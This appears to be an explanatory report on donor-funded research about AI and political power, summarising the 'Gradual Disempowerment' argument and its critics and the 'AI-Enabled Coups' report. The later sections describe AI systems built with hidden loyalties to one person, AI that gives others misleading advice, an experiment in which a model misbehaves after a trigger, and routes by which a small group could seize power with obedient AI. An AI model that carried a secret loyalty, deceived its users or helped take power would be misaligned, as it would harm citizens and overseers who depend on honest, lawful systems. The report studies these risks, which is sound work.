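# Donor-Funded Research on AI and Political Power since 2023

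## What AI safety donors fund and what political economy means

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, and private donors have funded much of it. The main AI safety donors, meaning funders whose AI giving began with catastrophic risk, are Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Since 2023 these donors have also begun funding research on who would hold power in a world with advanced AI. Researchers study whether a few people could use AI to take over a state, and whether ordinary citizens would keep any influence once companies and governments no longer needed their work. These questions belong to political economy, the study of how wealth and political power shape each other.

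### The donors

Coefficient Giving is the largest of these funders. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has supplied most of its money. Other donors gave more than $100 million through it in 2024 and had given over twice that in 2025 by the time it announced its new name, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Its staff choose causes before they choose grants, and they look for problems that markets neglect. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* says that companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in AI safety, which leaves a gap for philanthropy.

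The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes itself as a "virtual fund", which collects and evaluates applications so that donors can decide where to give. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his money from Skype (Kahn, *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, 2020). A changing group of outside assessors judges the applications. For each applicant, an assessor specifies how much good each further dollar would do, and Tallinn specifies in a similar way how far to defer to each assessor. Software turns these numbers into proposed grants, which Tallinn can adjust.

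This method lets a minority of assessors secure funding for a project that the others would not fund. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows that the AI & Democracy Foundation's entire recommendation came from the three assessors of a "Fairness" track, while the main track and a "Freedom" track both recommended nothing for it. The two special tracks returned in 2026. The fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* invited Freedom applications on avoiding "concentrations of authority" in governments and corporations, and Fairness applications on topics including monopolistic practices in advanced AI.

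Since 2018, Longview Philanthropy has mainly advised donors on how to give, chiefly those who give more than $1 million a year. It also runs funds that pool donors' money. Its staff find and vet possible grantees, recommend grants and check the results. Its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* lists advanced AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats as the organization's fields.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, gives grants and campaigns on AI policy. Elon Musk provided the seed money for its first AI safety grants. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a large gift in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment. The institute's *Finances* lists him as its largest donor by far. The institute refuses money from large technology companies and from AI developers. It awards many of its grants through calls for proposals,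 which are public invitations to apply for grants on a stated subject. Outside experts review the applications in confidence.

These funders overlap in money and people. Open Philanthropy's $15.2 million grant, *Longview Philanthropy General Support (October 2024)*, helped cover Longview's running costs. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Tallinn has been on the Future of Life Institute's board since the institute was founded and has donated to it. So when all four organizations take up a new subject within a couple of years, their choices are not four independent judgments that the subject matters.

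Up to 2023, AI safety donors spent most of their AI money on technical alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), the governance of frontier models (rules and tests for the most capable systems) and forecasting. Open Philanthropy said its AI program paid for technical work to make accidents less likely, and for research on strategy and policy to prepare society for major advances. In late 2023 it opened one call for proposals to test agents built on large language models and another for studies and forecasts of the models' effects on the world. Coefficient Giving later summarized both calls in an annual review. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 grantees included Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, and AI Impacts, which surveys researchers about when advanced AI will arrive.

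Economics entered this work through forecasts of how fast the economy would grow, and how soon, if machines could do research. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report on this in 2021. Growth economics of this kind is about the size and timing of a boom. Who would own the proceeds, and what the owners could then do to everyone else, received much less attention.

### Political economy

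Economists, political scientists and sociologists study political economy in different ways. The Belgian general strike of 1893 is a good example of an event they would study differently. That April, parliament rejected universal male suffrage, and the Belgian Labour Party called the strike. Within about a week, parliament gave a vote to every man aged 25 or over, with one or two extra votes for men who had property, education or a household to support.

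An economist would treat this as a bargain. Mine and factory owners lost output each day of the strike, but a wider electorate threatened them with higher taxes and wages later. They had reason to give way once the strike looked more expensive than extending the vote. The economist would also ask why the workers held out for a vote instead of a raise. A plausible answer is that employers can take back a raise once everyone has returned to work, whereas parliament cannot so easily take back the right to vote.

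A political scientist would spend more time on the parliament and the state, asking how Catholic and Liberal deputies settled on extra votes for better-off men and how long the government could count on its soldiers and civic guards. They would also compare the 1893 strike with the one in 1902, when Belgian workers demanded an equal vote and lost. The country needed its miners about as much in both years, so the value of their labor cannot by itself explain both outcomes.

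A sociologist would first ask how so many people managed to stop work together. The answer would involve the mining villages, cooperative shops, mutual-aid funds and party meeting houses where workers learned to trust each other and to think of themselves as a class with a claim on the state. It would also cover the people the movement left out, such as Belgian women, who did not win the vote in national elections on equal terms until 1948.

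Advanced AI could be relevant to each of these accounts. If machines ran the mines, a strike would cost the owners little. If machines did the policing, the government would not have to worry about whether its guards would obey. And people who no longer worked side by side might find it harder to organize. Economics alone would be more useful for studying the lost output than for studying whether guards obey or how people organize.

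### Three ways of losing power

People could lose power to AI systems that act against them, to a few people who command AI, or to institutions that no longer need them. Suppose, for example, that autonomous weapons come to do most of a country's fighting. If the weapons pursue goals that nobody intended and stop accepting orders, people have lost power to AI systems. If the weapons obey every order from one general, power has passed to a person who would once have needed thousands of willing soldiers to take it. If the weapons obey the lawful government, nobody has seized power, but people can still lose power to the government because it no longer needs recruits and so has one less reason to keep the population content.

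The remedies also differ. Technical alignment addresses weapons that ignore orders. It does not stop the general and could even help, since anyone planning a coup would want reliable machines. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* explains that people who tried to centralize power in the past needed employees, soldiers, bureaucrats and judges, any of whom could refuse. The general is dangerous because automation replaces those people. The government that no longer needs its citizens is harder to deal with than either the rogue weapons or the general, because no machine has malfunctioned and nobody has broken a law.

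Before 2023, the work these donors funded focused mainly on the risk of losing control of AI systems. Alignment research addresses this risk directly, and so did much of the testing and forecasting. Governance work kept the same emphasis for some time. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance, issued before the organization changed its name, invited work under six headings: technical mechanisms, government policy, company policy, international governance, law, and threat analysis. Applicants had to show that their work bore on global catastrophe, and the examples given were misuse by malicious people and loss of control over autonomous systems. Antitrust appeared under law, but no heading covered the distribution of income or what happens to a government that can manage without its citizens' work and taxes.

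The donors group these dangers differently. Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* covers tyrannical governments, corporations stronger than elected governments, and AI that amasses power with no human in charge in a single problem statement. Two years later, Longview asked more narrowly for proposals on the extreme concentration of power and discouraged work on "adjacent issues like AI safety or existing inequalities". Its call included falling wages and states that live on income from AI under the heading "Political economy for a changed world", but largely because a society that handles such changes badly is more likely to end in despotism. On that view, citizens' gradual loss of importance matters mainly because it could lead to rule by a few. A political scientist or sociologist might well think that loss worth studying even if it never led to despotism.

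### Earlier work and the sequence since 2024

Several writers addressed parts of the subject before any of these donors opened a call on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2018), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showed how labor-saving technology can leave workers poorer unless someone redistributes the gains. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control in which machines become very good at hitting measurable targets and society drifts away from what people care about but cannot measure. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could let institutions keep the same goals for an extraordinarily long time. Alan Chan and colleagues, in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023),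 warned of "collective disempowerment" as societies hand over more decisions to AI.

Longview's call contains a version of the lock-in argument. Authoritarian rule can end when leaders die, when foreign powers intervene or when citizens rebel, but a global regime that relied on AI might survive all three. Korinek and Stiglitz are economists and wrote for other economists. None of the four works appeared in a journal of political science or sociology.

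The calls and the main texts then followed within about two years:

- **Summer 2024:** Future of Life Institute's *New $4 million grants program!* announces a call for projects against AI-driven power concentration.
- **January 2025:** Jan Kulveit and colleagues publish *Gradual Disempowerment*, on the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.
- **April 2025:** Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar publish *AI-Enabled Coups*, on how a small group could seize power.
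- **April 2025:** Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine publish the essays of *The Intelligence Curse*, on states and firms that lose their reason to invest in people.
- **2026:** Longview opens its call on extreme power concentration, with a deadline of July 2.

Davidson had written about growth and Finnveden about lock-in before they wrote about coups, so at least some of the new literature came from people who already worked on catastrophic risk. The dates alone do not show whether the money followed the ideas, since one call came before all three main texts and the other more than a year after them. Have the donors turned toward political economy, or have they added another catastrophe to their existing list? And does the research they fund draw on political science and sociology as well as economics, or mostly on the methods of people already in the field?

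## The argument that people gradually lose influence over institutions

Humanity could lose control of its own civilization without any AI system trying to take it, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The six authors, who include the machine learning researchers David Krueger and David Duvenaud, describe a slow process in which companies, audiences and governments replace people with AI because it works better or costs less. They also published the argument in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning that year, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They make six claims:

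1. Large institutions such as markets and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep institutions this way explicitly, through acts such as voting, and implicitly, because institutions need human work and thought.
3. If institutions come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
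5. Institutions influence one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several institutions drift away from human interests together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive.

Explicit control means what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting, boycotting or going on strike. Implicit influence requires no such intention. A commuter can buy coffee because farmers, truck drivers and baristas work for pay, and she can afford it because some employer needs her work. None of them has to care about her. Similarly, a government that needs skilled workers has reason to run schools, whatever its leaders think of ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues consider implicit influence more important than explicit control, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.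 Explicit control also depends on implicit influence, as the Belgian general strike depended on employers needing the workers.

### The economy

In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to describe a loop in which people earn money by making things for others, then decide with their spending what companies make next. If AI did the work, companies would pay for computing power instead of wages, households would have less to spend, and companies would cater to whoever still had money.

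Earlier machines did not break the loop, because each took over a narrow task and people moved on to others. Someone using a calculator still had to know which sum to do. AI could take over the new tasks as well. The paper includes a sketch, inspired by simulations that Korinek and Suh published in 2024, in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines have taken over the last task. If the sketch is right, a few years of rising pay would be weak evidence about later wages.

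Each decision to hand work to AI can be sensible for whoever makes it. A firm whose managers check every purchase may lose business to one that lets AI buy at machine speed. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for their staff but face few equivalent rules for AI systems. Students who expect machines to take over a profession stop training for it, which gives employers more reason to automate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes gradual disempowerment as a build-up of such local, often rational decisions to delegate. Humanity has no central authority that could stop this build-up.

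In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, accepts that people would stop earning wages but denies that humanity would lose out to its machines. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied workers could push those wages down to running costs, and governments could tax whatever was left. Owners would not need to understand the new economy, since they could have AI invest for them.

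Davidson expects a small fraction of people to hold most of the wealth, and therefore sees the economic danger as a few people gaining power over the rest. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on the economist Philip Trammell's website, gives two reasons to expect this concentration of wealth, both from the economist Thomas Piketty: rich people save a larger share of their income, and they earn higher returns because large funds can hire better managers and access more investments.

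Kulveit and colleagues had already cited an essay that argues against relying on ownership, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, and Kulveit and colleagues use England as the example. The aristocrats owned most of the capital, controlled politics, and were well placed to make the large investments that factories, railways and canals needed. They still lost their dominance within one or two centuries.

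Millidge gives several reasons. Landowners held their wealth in land, while the new wealth came from factories. They could not invest across the whole economy, because most of the growth came from firms that did not yet exist. A landlord could take nearly all of a field's yield in rent because he knew what it would be, but only the industrialist knew what a factory on the same field would earn. And people who did invest knew less about the business than its managers did and had less control over it.

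The losses also compound. If the original owners keep a fraction *c* of their share of the economy in each round of growth, they hold *c*<sup>*n*</sup> of their original share after *n* rounds. If they keep 99% each round, they lose half their original share in 69 rounds. If they keep 50%, they have less than 1% of it left after seven. Millidge suspects that the true figure is below 50%. The owners can still get richer, because the economy may grow faster than their share shrinks.

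Some readers who commented on a copy of Millidge's essay on the forum LessWrong were not persuaded. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another thought that the comparison with aristocrats would not hold if AI were reliable, because it would be as if a proportionate share of the industrialists and workers had devoted themselves to enriching the aristocrats. Historians of the British landed class have found that many families moved money into mines and railways, and that their political prominence declined more than their wealth.

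The aristocracy is therefore good evidence that a class can stay comfortable while losing control of a country, but weaker evidence that humans would lose out to machines, because other humans displaced the aristocrats. For humanity as a whole to gradually lose its wealth to AI systems, those systems would have to hold and invest money for themselves. Davidson sees no reason why competition would lead to that, since an owner can let AI make money without supervision and still keep the proceeds. Millidge wants to stop anyone from creating AI populations that can trade and support themselves. He also thinks there is little direct economic incentive to build them, and expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in the autonomy that companies allow.

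### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They treat it as an evolutionary process in which ideas compete to be copied. Until now, ideas have depended on people to hold and spread them. Recipes and crafts spread because they helped the people who learned them, and a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. Harmful ideologies have still done great damage, but they needed enough living followers to survive.

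That limit could disappear once AI systems write, recommend and consume much of the world's culture. Ideas might then spread because they are easy for machines to process and repeat. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data. Other companies' models could later take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

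AI could also speed up cultural change. It took people years to learn to distrust spam and to recognize online radicalization, and they may not have years to get used to each new kind of propaganda or artificial companion. Davidson, who disputes much of the economic argument, accepts that culture has had to keep people alive and productive, and that this constraint would end if their labor were no longer needed.

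Davidson expects consumers to provide a new constraint on harmful content. He argues that if people still have most of the money, they will decide what sells. He expects those who fall for harmful content to do visibly worse than those who avoid it, and others to copy the people who are flourishing. Kulveit has replied that this argument takes consumers' preferences as given, when culture largely creates them. His example was anonymous accounts that influence right-wing discussion in the United States but are run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money.

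*Memetic Capture* (2026) extends the reply by arguing that people usually notice when they lose a job or a right, but may not notice a cultural loss because it changes the preferences they would use to judge it. They may therefore never object through elections or boycotts. The claim is plausible but hard to test, since people may be content because their culture still serves them or because their wants have changed without their noticing.

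### The state

Kulveit and colleagues examine taxes, the security forces and the legal system. Most governments depend on taxes from people's work, so they benefit when people are educated and productive. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, governments would have less to gain from investing in their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. They also mention South Korea and Taiwan, which had autocratic governments that needed educated citizens and the rule of law, and which became democracies two generations later.

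Security forces restrain a government because their members come from the population. They can refuse an order to shoot, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff the secret police. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would remove much of this restraint, and the surveillance could also help a government stop protests before they began.

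Judges and officials use their discretion to soften rules. AI systems that drafted and interpreted the law might leave less room for discretion, and might produce rules so complicated that nobody could contest a decision without another AI system's help. Governments would still have reasons to adopt these systems. AI administrators could be cheap and consistent, they would not take bribes or build up a following of their own, and a country that refused to use them might fall behind its rivals.

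*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents called the "A-corp", responds to the worry about gradual disempowerment partly by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but they question how much voting would change. They worry that politicians will ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, while voters will find it harder to follow what the government does and their unhappiness will do the government less harm.

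Davidson raises a different objection, that somebody would remain in charge. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. He asks why they would compete so fiercely that they all lose power if AI systems are honest with them. He agrees that a government might neglect citizens whose work it no longer needs, but thinks this would concentrate power among owners, executives and officials.

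Kulveit answered that a government's AI systems would probably serve the institution more than the person at its head. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. A president or chief executive who noticed they were losing power might also fight to keep it, and the process would then hardly be gradual.

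Both Davidson and Kulveit assume that AI could run most of a government. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt this in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They reject the idea of a truly "post-human bureaucracy" and compare large language models to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganize relations among people. On that view, a heavily automated government would still depend on people, though perhaps different ones.

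AI could also defend citizens. Davidson thinks many of the problems of overseeing an automated government would go away if everyone had an AI system that represented their political interests. Kulveit and colleagues list such "AI delegates" among their remedies. But Davidson says society might not choose to make AI truthful or to give people systems that represent them, even if engineers knew how.

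### How much people could lose

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay prosperous but control a shrinking part of the world. Suppose the economy grew twentyfold while the share of spending that people controlled fell from 100% to 10%. People would have twice as much to spend, but AI systems would direct the other 90% of spending. The paper's cultural example is the Indigenous peoples of North America. Modern tools have helped them make more elaborate traditional art and strengthen ties between tribes, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

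In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AI businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Companies might stop making goods that require a lot of resources, so housing could be scarce while virtual entertainment is almost free. The authors compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. The state might also come to treat human decisions as a security risk and remove people from government.

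Absolute disempowerment, in which all humans lose power, is harder to argue for because nearly everyone, including the rich and powerful, would have a strong reason to prevent it. Davidson guesses that if engineers solved technical alignment, it would be about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But he and Kulveit mean different things by alignment. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI did what its developers want and resolved conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson would be much less worried if AI were that good.

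Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument, and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Their AI systems do not seek power, but they are not fully aligned and spend some resources on goals that nobody values. Firms that use these systems freely get ahead. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, such as the idea that AI systems are entitled to goals of their own, and come to prefer assistants that play down the danger. Cautious people object to the business on moral grounds and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

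According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and a lasting lack of any realistic way to regain it. Depending on AI is not enough by itself. Davidson thinks a gradual process would give people time to understand the problem and respond with the help of better AI, so he would leave much of the work until later. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that people would need elections, protest and public debate to respond, and that these would be getting weaker at the same time.

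One LessWrong reader asked whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad, because they thought AI systems might deserve control over the future as much as human children do. This is a moral disagreement that the account of how institutions change can't settle.

### Why one institution may not rescue another

To examine whether a healthy institution could correct a failing one, Kulveit and colleagues look most closely at redistribution by the state. If AI did nearly all the work in a country, the government could tax the AI companies and pay each citizen as much as she used to earn. But when she worked, the government needed her taxes and her employer needed her labor, so both had something to lose if she withheld them. Under redistribution, the government could reduce her payments or attach conditions to them, and she would have nothing to withhold in return.

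Redistribution can replace citizens' lost income, but it leaves them relying on the goodwill of a government that no longer needs their taxes and so has less reason to help them. The paper calls this "shifting the burden". A later section examines how far the need for taxes has historically made governments listen to citizens.

Direct ownership might make people less dependent than government payments would. In the debate that followed, Kulveit answered that property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. One of his supporters added that a worker who loses her savings can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry. If nobody could earn wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

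Regulating culture to protect people from manipulative AI content would similarly give a government more control over what they could read and say. Companies' influence can also cause harm directly. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking, and AI companies have similar reasons to resist regulation.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit compares the usual response to this problem to a shell game. An economist says the state can regulate the economy, someone else says culture can restrain the state, and the problem moves from one institution to the next. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three institutions would need people less and less at the same time. Kulveit has heard this response especially often from specialists in a single field.

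Davidson asked why institutions that mostly serve people now would not keep one another doing so. The paper's reason is that they all face similar incentives: firms want cheaper labor, states want to keep up with rival states, and individuals enjoy their AI companions. Davidson thinks an agreement to resist these incentives is feasible, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and honest AI could help them negotiate. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard states and companies would compete, and neither has measured it.

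### Resistance and the speed of change

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the main weakness of these scenarios is that people put up little organized opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examined *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and found that every feedback loop in them makes the danger worse. Both leave little room for people to interpret what is happening, organize and push back. Jedlička expects "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, to clash with movements of people it has displaced.

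Jedlička cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and union action by writers to win rules on the use of AI. These examples show that people resist, which makes a smooth decline unlikely, but they give less reason to expect that resistance will succeed. As he acknowledges, the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the writers could bargain because studios still needed scripts from them. Kulveit and colleagues predict that this kind of leverage will disappear.

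Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union's labor protections and social insurance may absorb job losses better than American institutions do, and the Chinese government tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries that protect their citizens' influence in this way will fall behind those that do not. Jedlička thinks countries are more likely to take lasting separate paths than to converge on a single global loss of influence.

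Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organizational change will determine how fast society changes. For example, AI may find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years. They criticize both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Two of them had made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

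Slower change would give voters more elections in which to notice a loss of influence and reverse it, but it would not refute Kulveit and colleagues, who set no timetable. Governments may also miss slow changes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes officials who rush emergency relief to industries near collapse while people's role in the economy declines unnoticed. The sharper disagreement is about institutions, which Kapoor and colleagues regard as a source of stability that people can and should reform. Kulveit and colleagues expect would-be reformers to lose influence along with everyone else.

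### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They suggest four kinds of work, beginning with measurement. Economists could report the share of GDP that goes to AI separately from the shares for labor and capital, and count how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Other researchers could track how much popular media people still create, or how complicated legislation has become.

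Governments could also limit AI's influence directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support people and subsidize their participation in important fields. The authors regard most such limits as stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that adopts it alone may lose ground to others.

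*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax of this kind on the units of text that language models process. It argues for acting early because governments may later lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax would raise money for people who had lost their wages, but it would also make the government more reliant on AI for revenue, which is the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

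A third approach, strengthening people's influence, includes faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws and official decisions that people can understand without AI, and the AI delegates that would bargain for their users. The paper argues that more democracy would not be enough by itself, since AI-driven culture could change what voters want.

The fourth approach in "Gradual Disempowerment" is "ecosystem alignment", research into how a whole civilization of people and AI systems could continue to serve human interests. The paper concedes that nobody has yet described convincingly what success would look like. This approach is the least developed of the four, and the others partly depend on it, because researchers cannot measure a loss of influence without deciding how much influence people ought to have.

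### Attempts to measure and model the process

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's actual use of language models. It studies "situational disempowerment", which affects a person in a particular interaction, and contrasts this with the more permanent, structural process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Situational disempowerment could contribute to the structural kind. For example, people working with AI might produce work that expresses different values from the work they would produce alone. If those teams are also cheaper or more capable, they will win the business, and important work will move away from human values even though a person took part in all of it.

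*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes notation for describing whole societies. One score rates effective human influence from 0 to 1, and another falls as the estimated chance of permanently losing that influence rises. With separate scores, the notation can describe a society where people have little influence now but could realistically recover it. It does not specify how influence is divided among people, so a high score could describe either a democracy or a country that a few owners control. Davidson and Kulveit disagree about that distinction.

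*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a formal model of economic growth in which the outcome depends on how much AI can automate. If some essential tasks still need human thought, that thought remains the bottleneck. AI's share of income rises at first but later shrinks toward zero, and inequality falls back toward its earlier level. If AI can do every essential task, its share of all cognitive work approaches 100%, growth speeds up, and physical capital becomes the bottleneck.

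How much people gain from the faster growth depends on who controls the proceeds. As long as human-owned companies collect them, human owners receive the income and governments can redistribute it. If AI systems keep the proceeds, the older human economy's share of the total shrinks toward zero and people no longer benefit from growth. The model shows what follows from each arrangement, but not why owners would let AI systems keep the money.

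## The argument that a small group could seize power with AI

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could allow a small group, or even one person, to take over a country, including an established democracy. Such a takeover would be deliberate, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen even if nobody wanted power. Forethought is a research organization that studies how the world should prepare for AI far more capable than people. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the work while employed by Open Philanthropy.

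The argument starts from the premise that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Longview later made the same point in its call. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the podcast host Daniel Filan the example of Ghana, where officers took power but handed it back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society disliked how they governed. With sufficiently powerful AI, the officers might have been able to replace the people who would not cooperate.

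Plotters have often needed only a small part of the army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with just a few battalions. Davidson, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, argues that soldiers don't want to fight each other and prefer to be on the winning side, so most units will do nothing if the plotters can convince the army that they have already won. This rarely works in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be too. Military robots would not provide the same protection unless somebody built them to refuse to join a coup.

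### Loyalty and access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make coups easier: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

An AI system has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or a small group over the law and institutions. Davidson and his coauthors don't expect this by default, since armies and governments would be under pressure to buy AI that obeys the law. But a president is often the formal head of the armed forces, so a demand that military robots obey the president could sound proper. In a confrontation with a rival country, an army might rush to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the president, without deciding which comes first. Davidson told Filan that the US Constitution may not clearly forbid such an army, although he thinks it would violate the document's intent.

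A secret loyalty is one built into an AI system and hidden from those who use or inspect it. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about the heads of AI companies. A chief executive whose AI workforce already obeyed him could order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems could pass this loyalty on to their successors, including some that an army later bought. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, have shown that a model can behave well until it encounters a sign that the year has changed, and then misbehave. Davidson notes that they designed this experiment to illustrate accidental misalignment. It is weaker evidence of how well one person could hide a loyalty from others who were looking for it.

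Exclusive access means that a few people control the most capable AI while others have only weaker systems. Few companies can afford to develop the most advanced AI, and costs are rising. If AI took over AI research, the leading company could also extend its lead. Its executives, or government officials, might then keep the best systems to themselves and cite security as the reason.

An openly obedient AI workforce, secretly loyal AI, and exclusive access to the best AI each make the others worse. The workforce could build secret loyalties into other AI systems with no employees to report it. Someone with exclusive access could ask the best AI how to persuade an army to adopt loyal systems, and whether those systems were loyal enough. A secretly loyal AI could also create exclusive access by doing its best work for the person it serves and giving everyone else poor or misleading advice.

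The report illustrates this with a hypothetical US government project that takes over all advanced AI development in 2030. Its director replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has them make later systems secretly loyal to him. No outside organization is advanced enough to notice. The armed forces adopt the later systems, which the director then uses to take power.

### Routes to power

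In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson described to Robert Wiblin (2025) three ways a small group could seize power with AI: turning existing armed forces against the government, using elected office to dismantle checks on power, and building a private force.

A military coup could come from a commander whose machines openly obey him, from someone to whom they are secretly loyal, or from someone with far better hacking abilities than the army's defenders. The army would not have to be fully automated. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if a tenth of the army were loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing during the crisis.

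An elected leader could take a more familiar path that does not require military robots. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the 20th century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, after its leaders had weakened the courts and legislature. Leaders who do this still rely on officials, who can delay an order, refuse it or tell a journalist, but AI replacements might do none of these things. Governments also have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use, so cheap AI labor could let a leader watch more people and prosecute opponents selectively.

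Building a private army has always taken many people and a lot of time, so governments could notice and stop it. Davidson and his coauthors think a company with a large lead in AI might automate both weapons research and manufacturing, and build a force in months with few human witnesses. This is the most speculative route. Companies have helped stage coups before, but Davidson's main example is rich American fruit companies operating in much poorer countries.

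He thinks a company would face bigger technical obstacles than a president. A president could openly demand loyal AI and call it legitimate, but a company would have to hide the loyalty from employees, auditors and customers, possibly for years, because someone could later test a stored copy with better tools. Armed forces would also use hundreds of specialized AI systems, and military contractors would check the designs, so a loyalty hidden in a general-purpose model might never reach the weapons. But a company already has exclusive access to its own best models, while a president would have to get that access.

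Davidson told Filan that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might require a couple of steps with a chance of around 40% each, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the plan then working. Two such steps together have a 16% chance. He added that the figure should perhaps be higher, because a president and a company could each attempt a coup. The estimate is a guess with no data behind it, useful mainly as a sign that he considers the risk about as large as that of AI itself taking over. He thinks China and Russia are at greater risk of an executive coup, since their leaders already have most of the power they would need.

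### How capable the AI would have to be

AI could not do any of this in 2025, as the paper acknowledges. Its argument concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. The paper describes such systems as plausible within five or ten years, and many researchers and industry leaders agreed.

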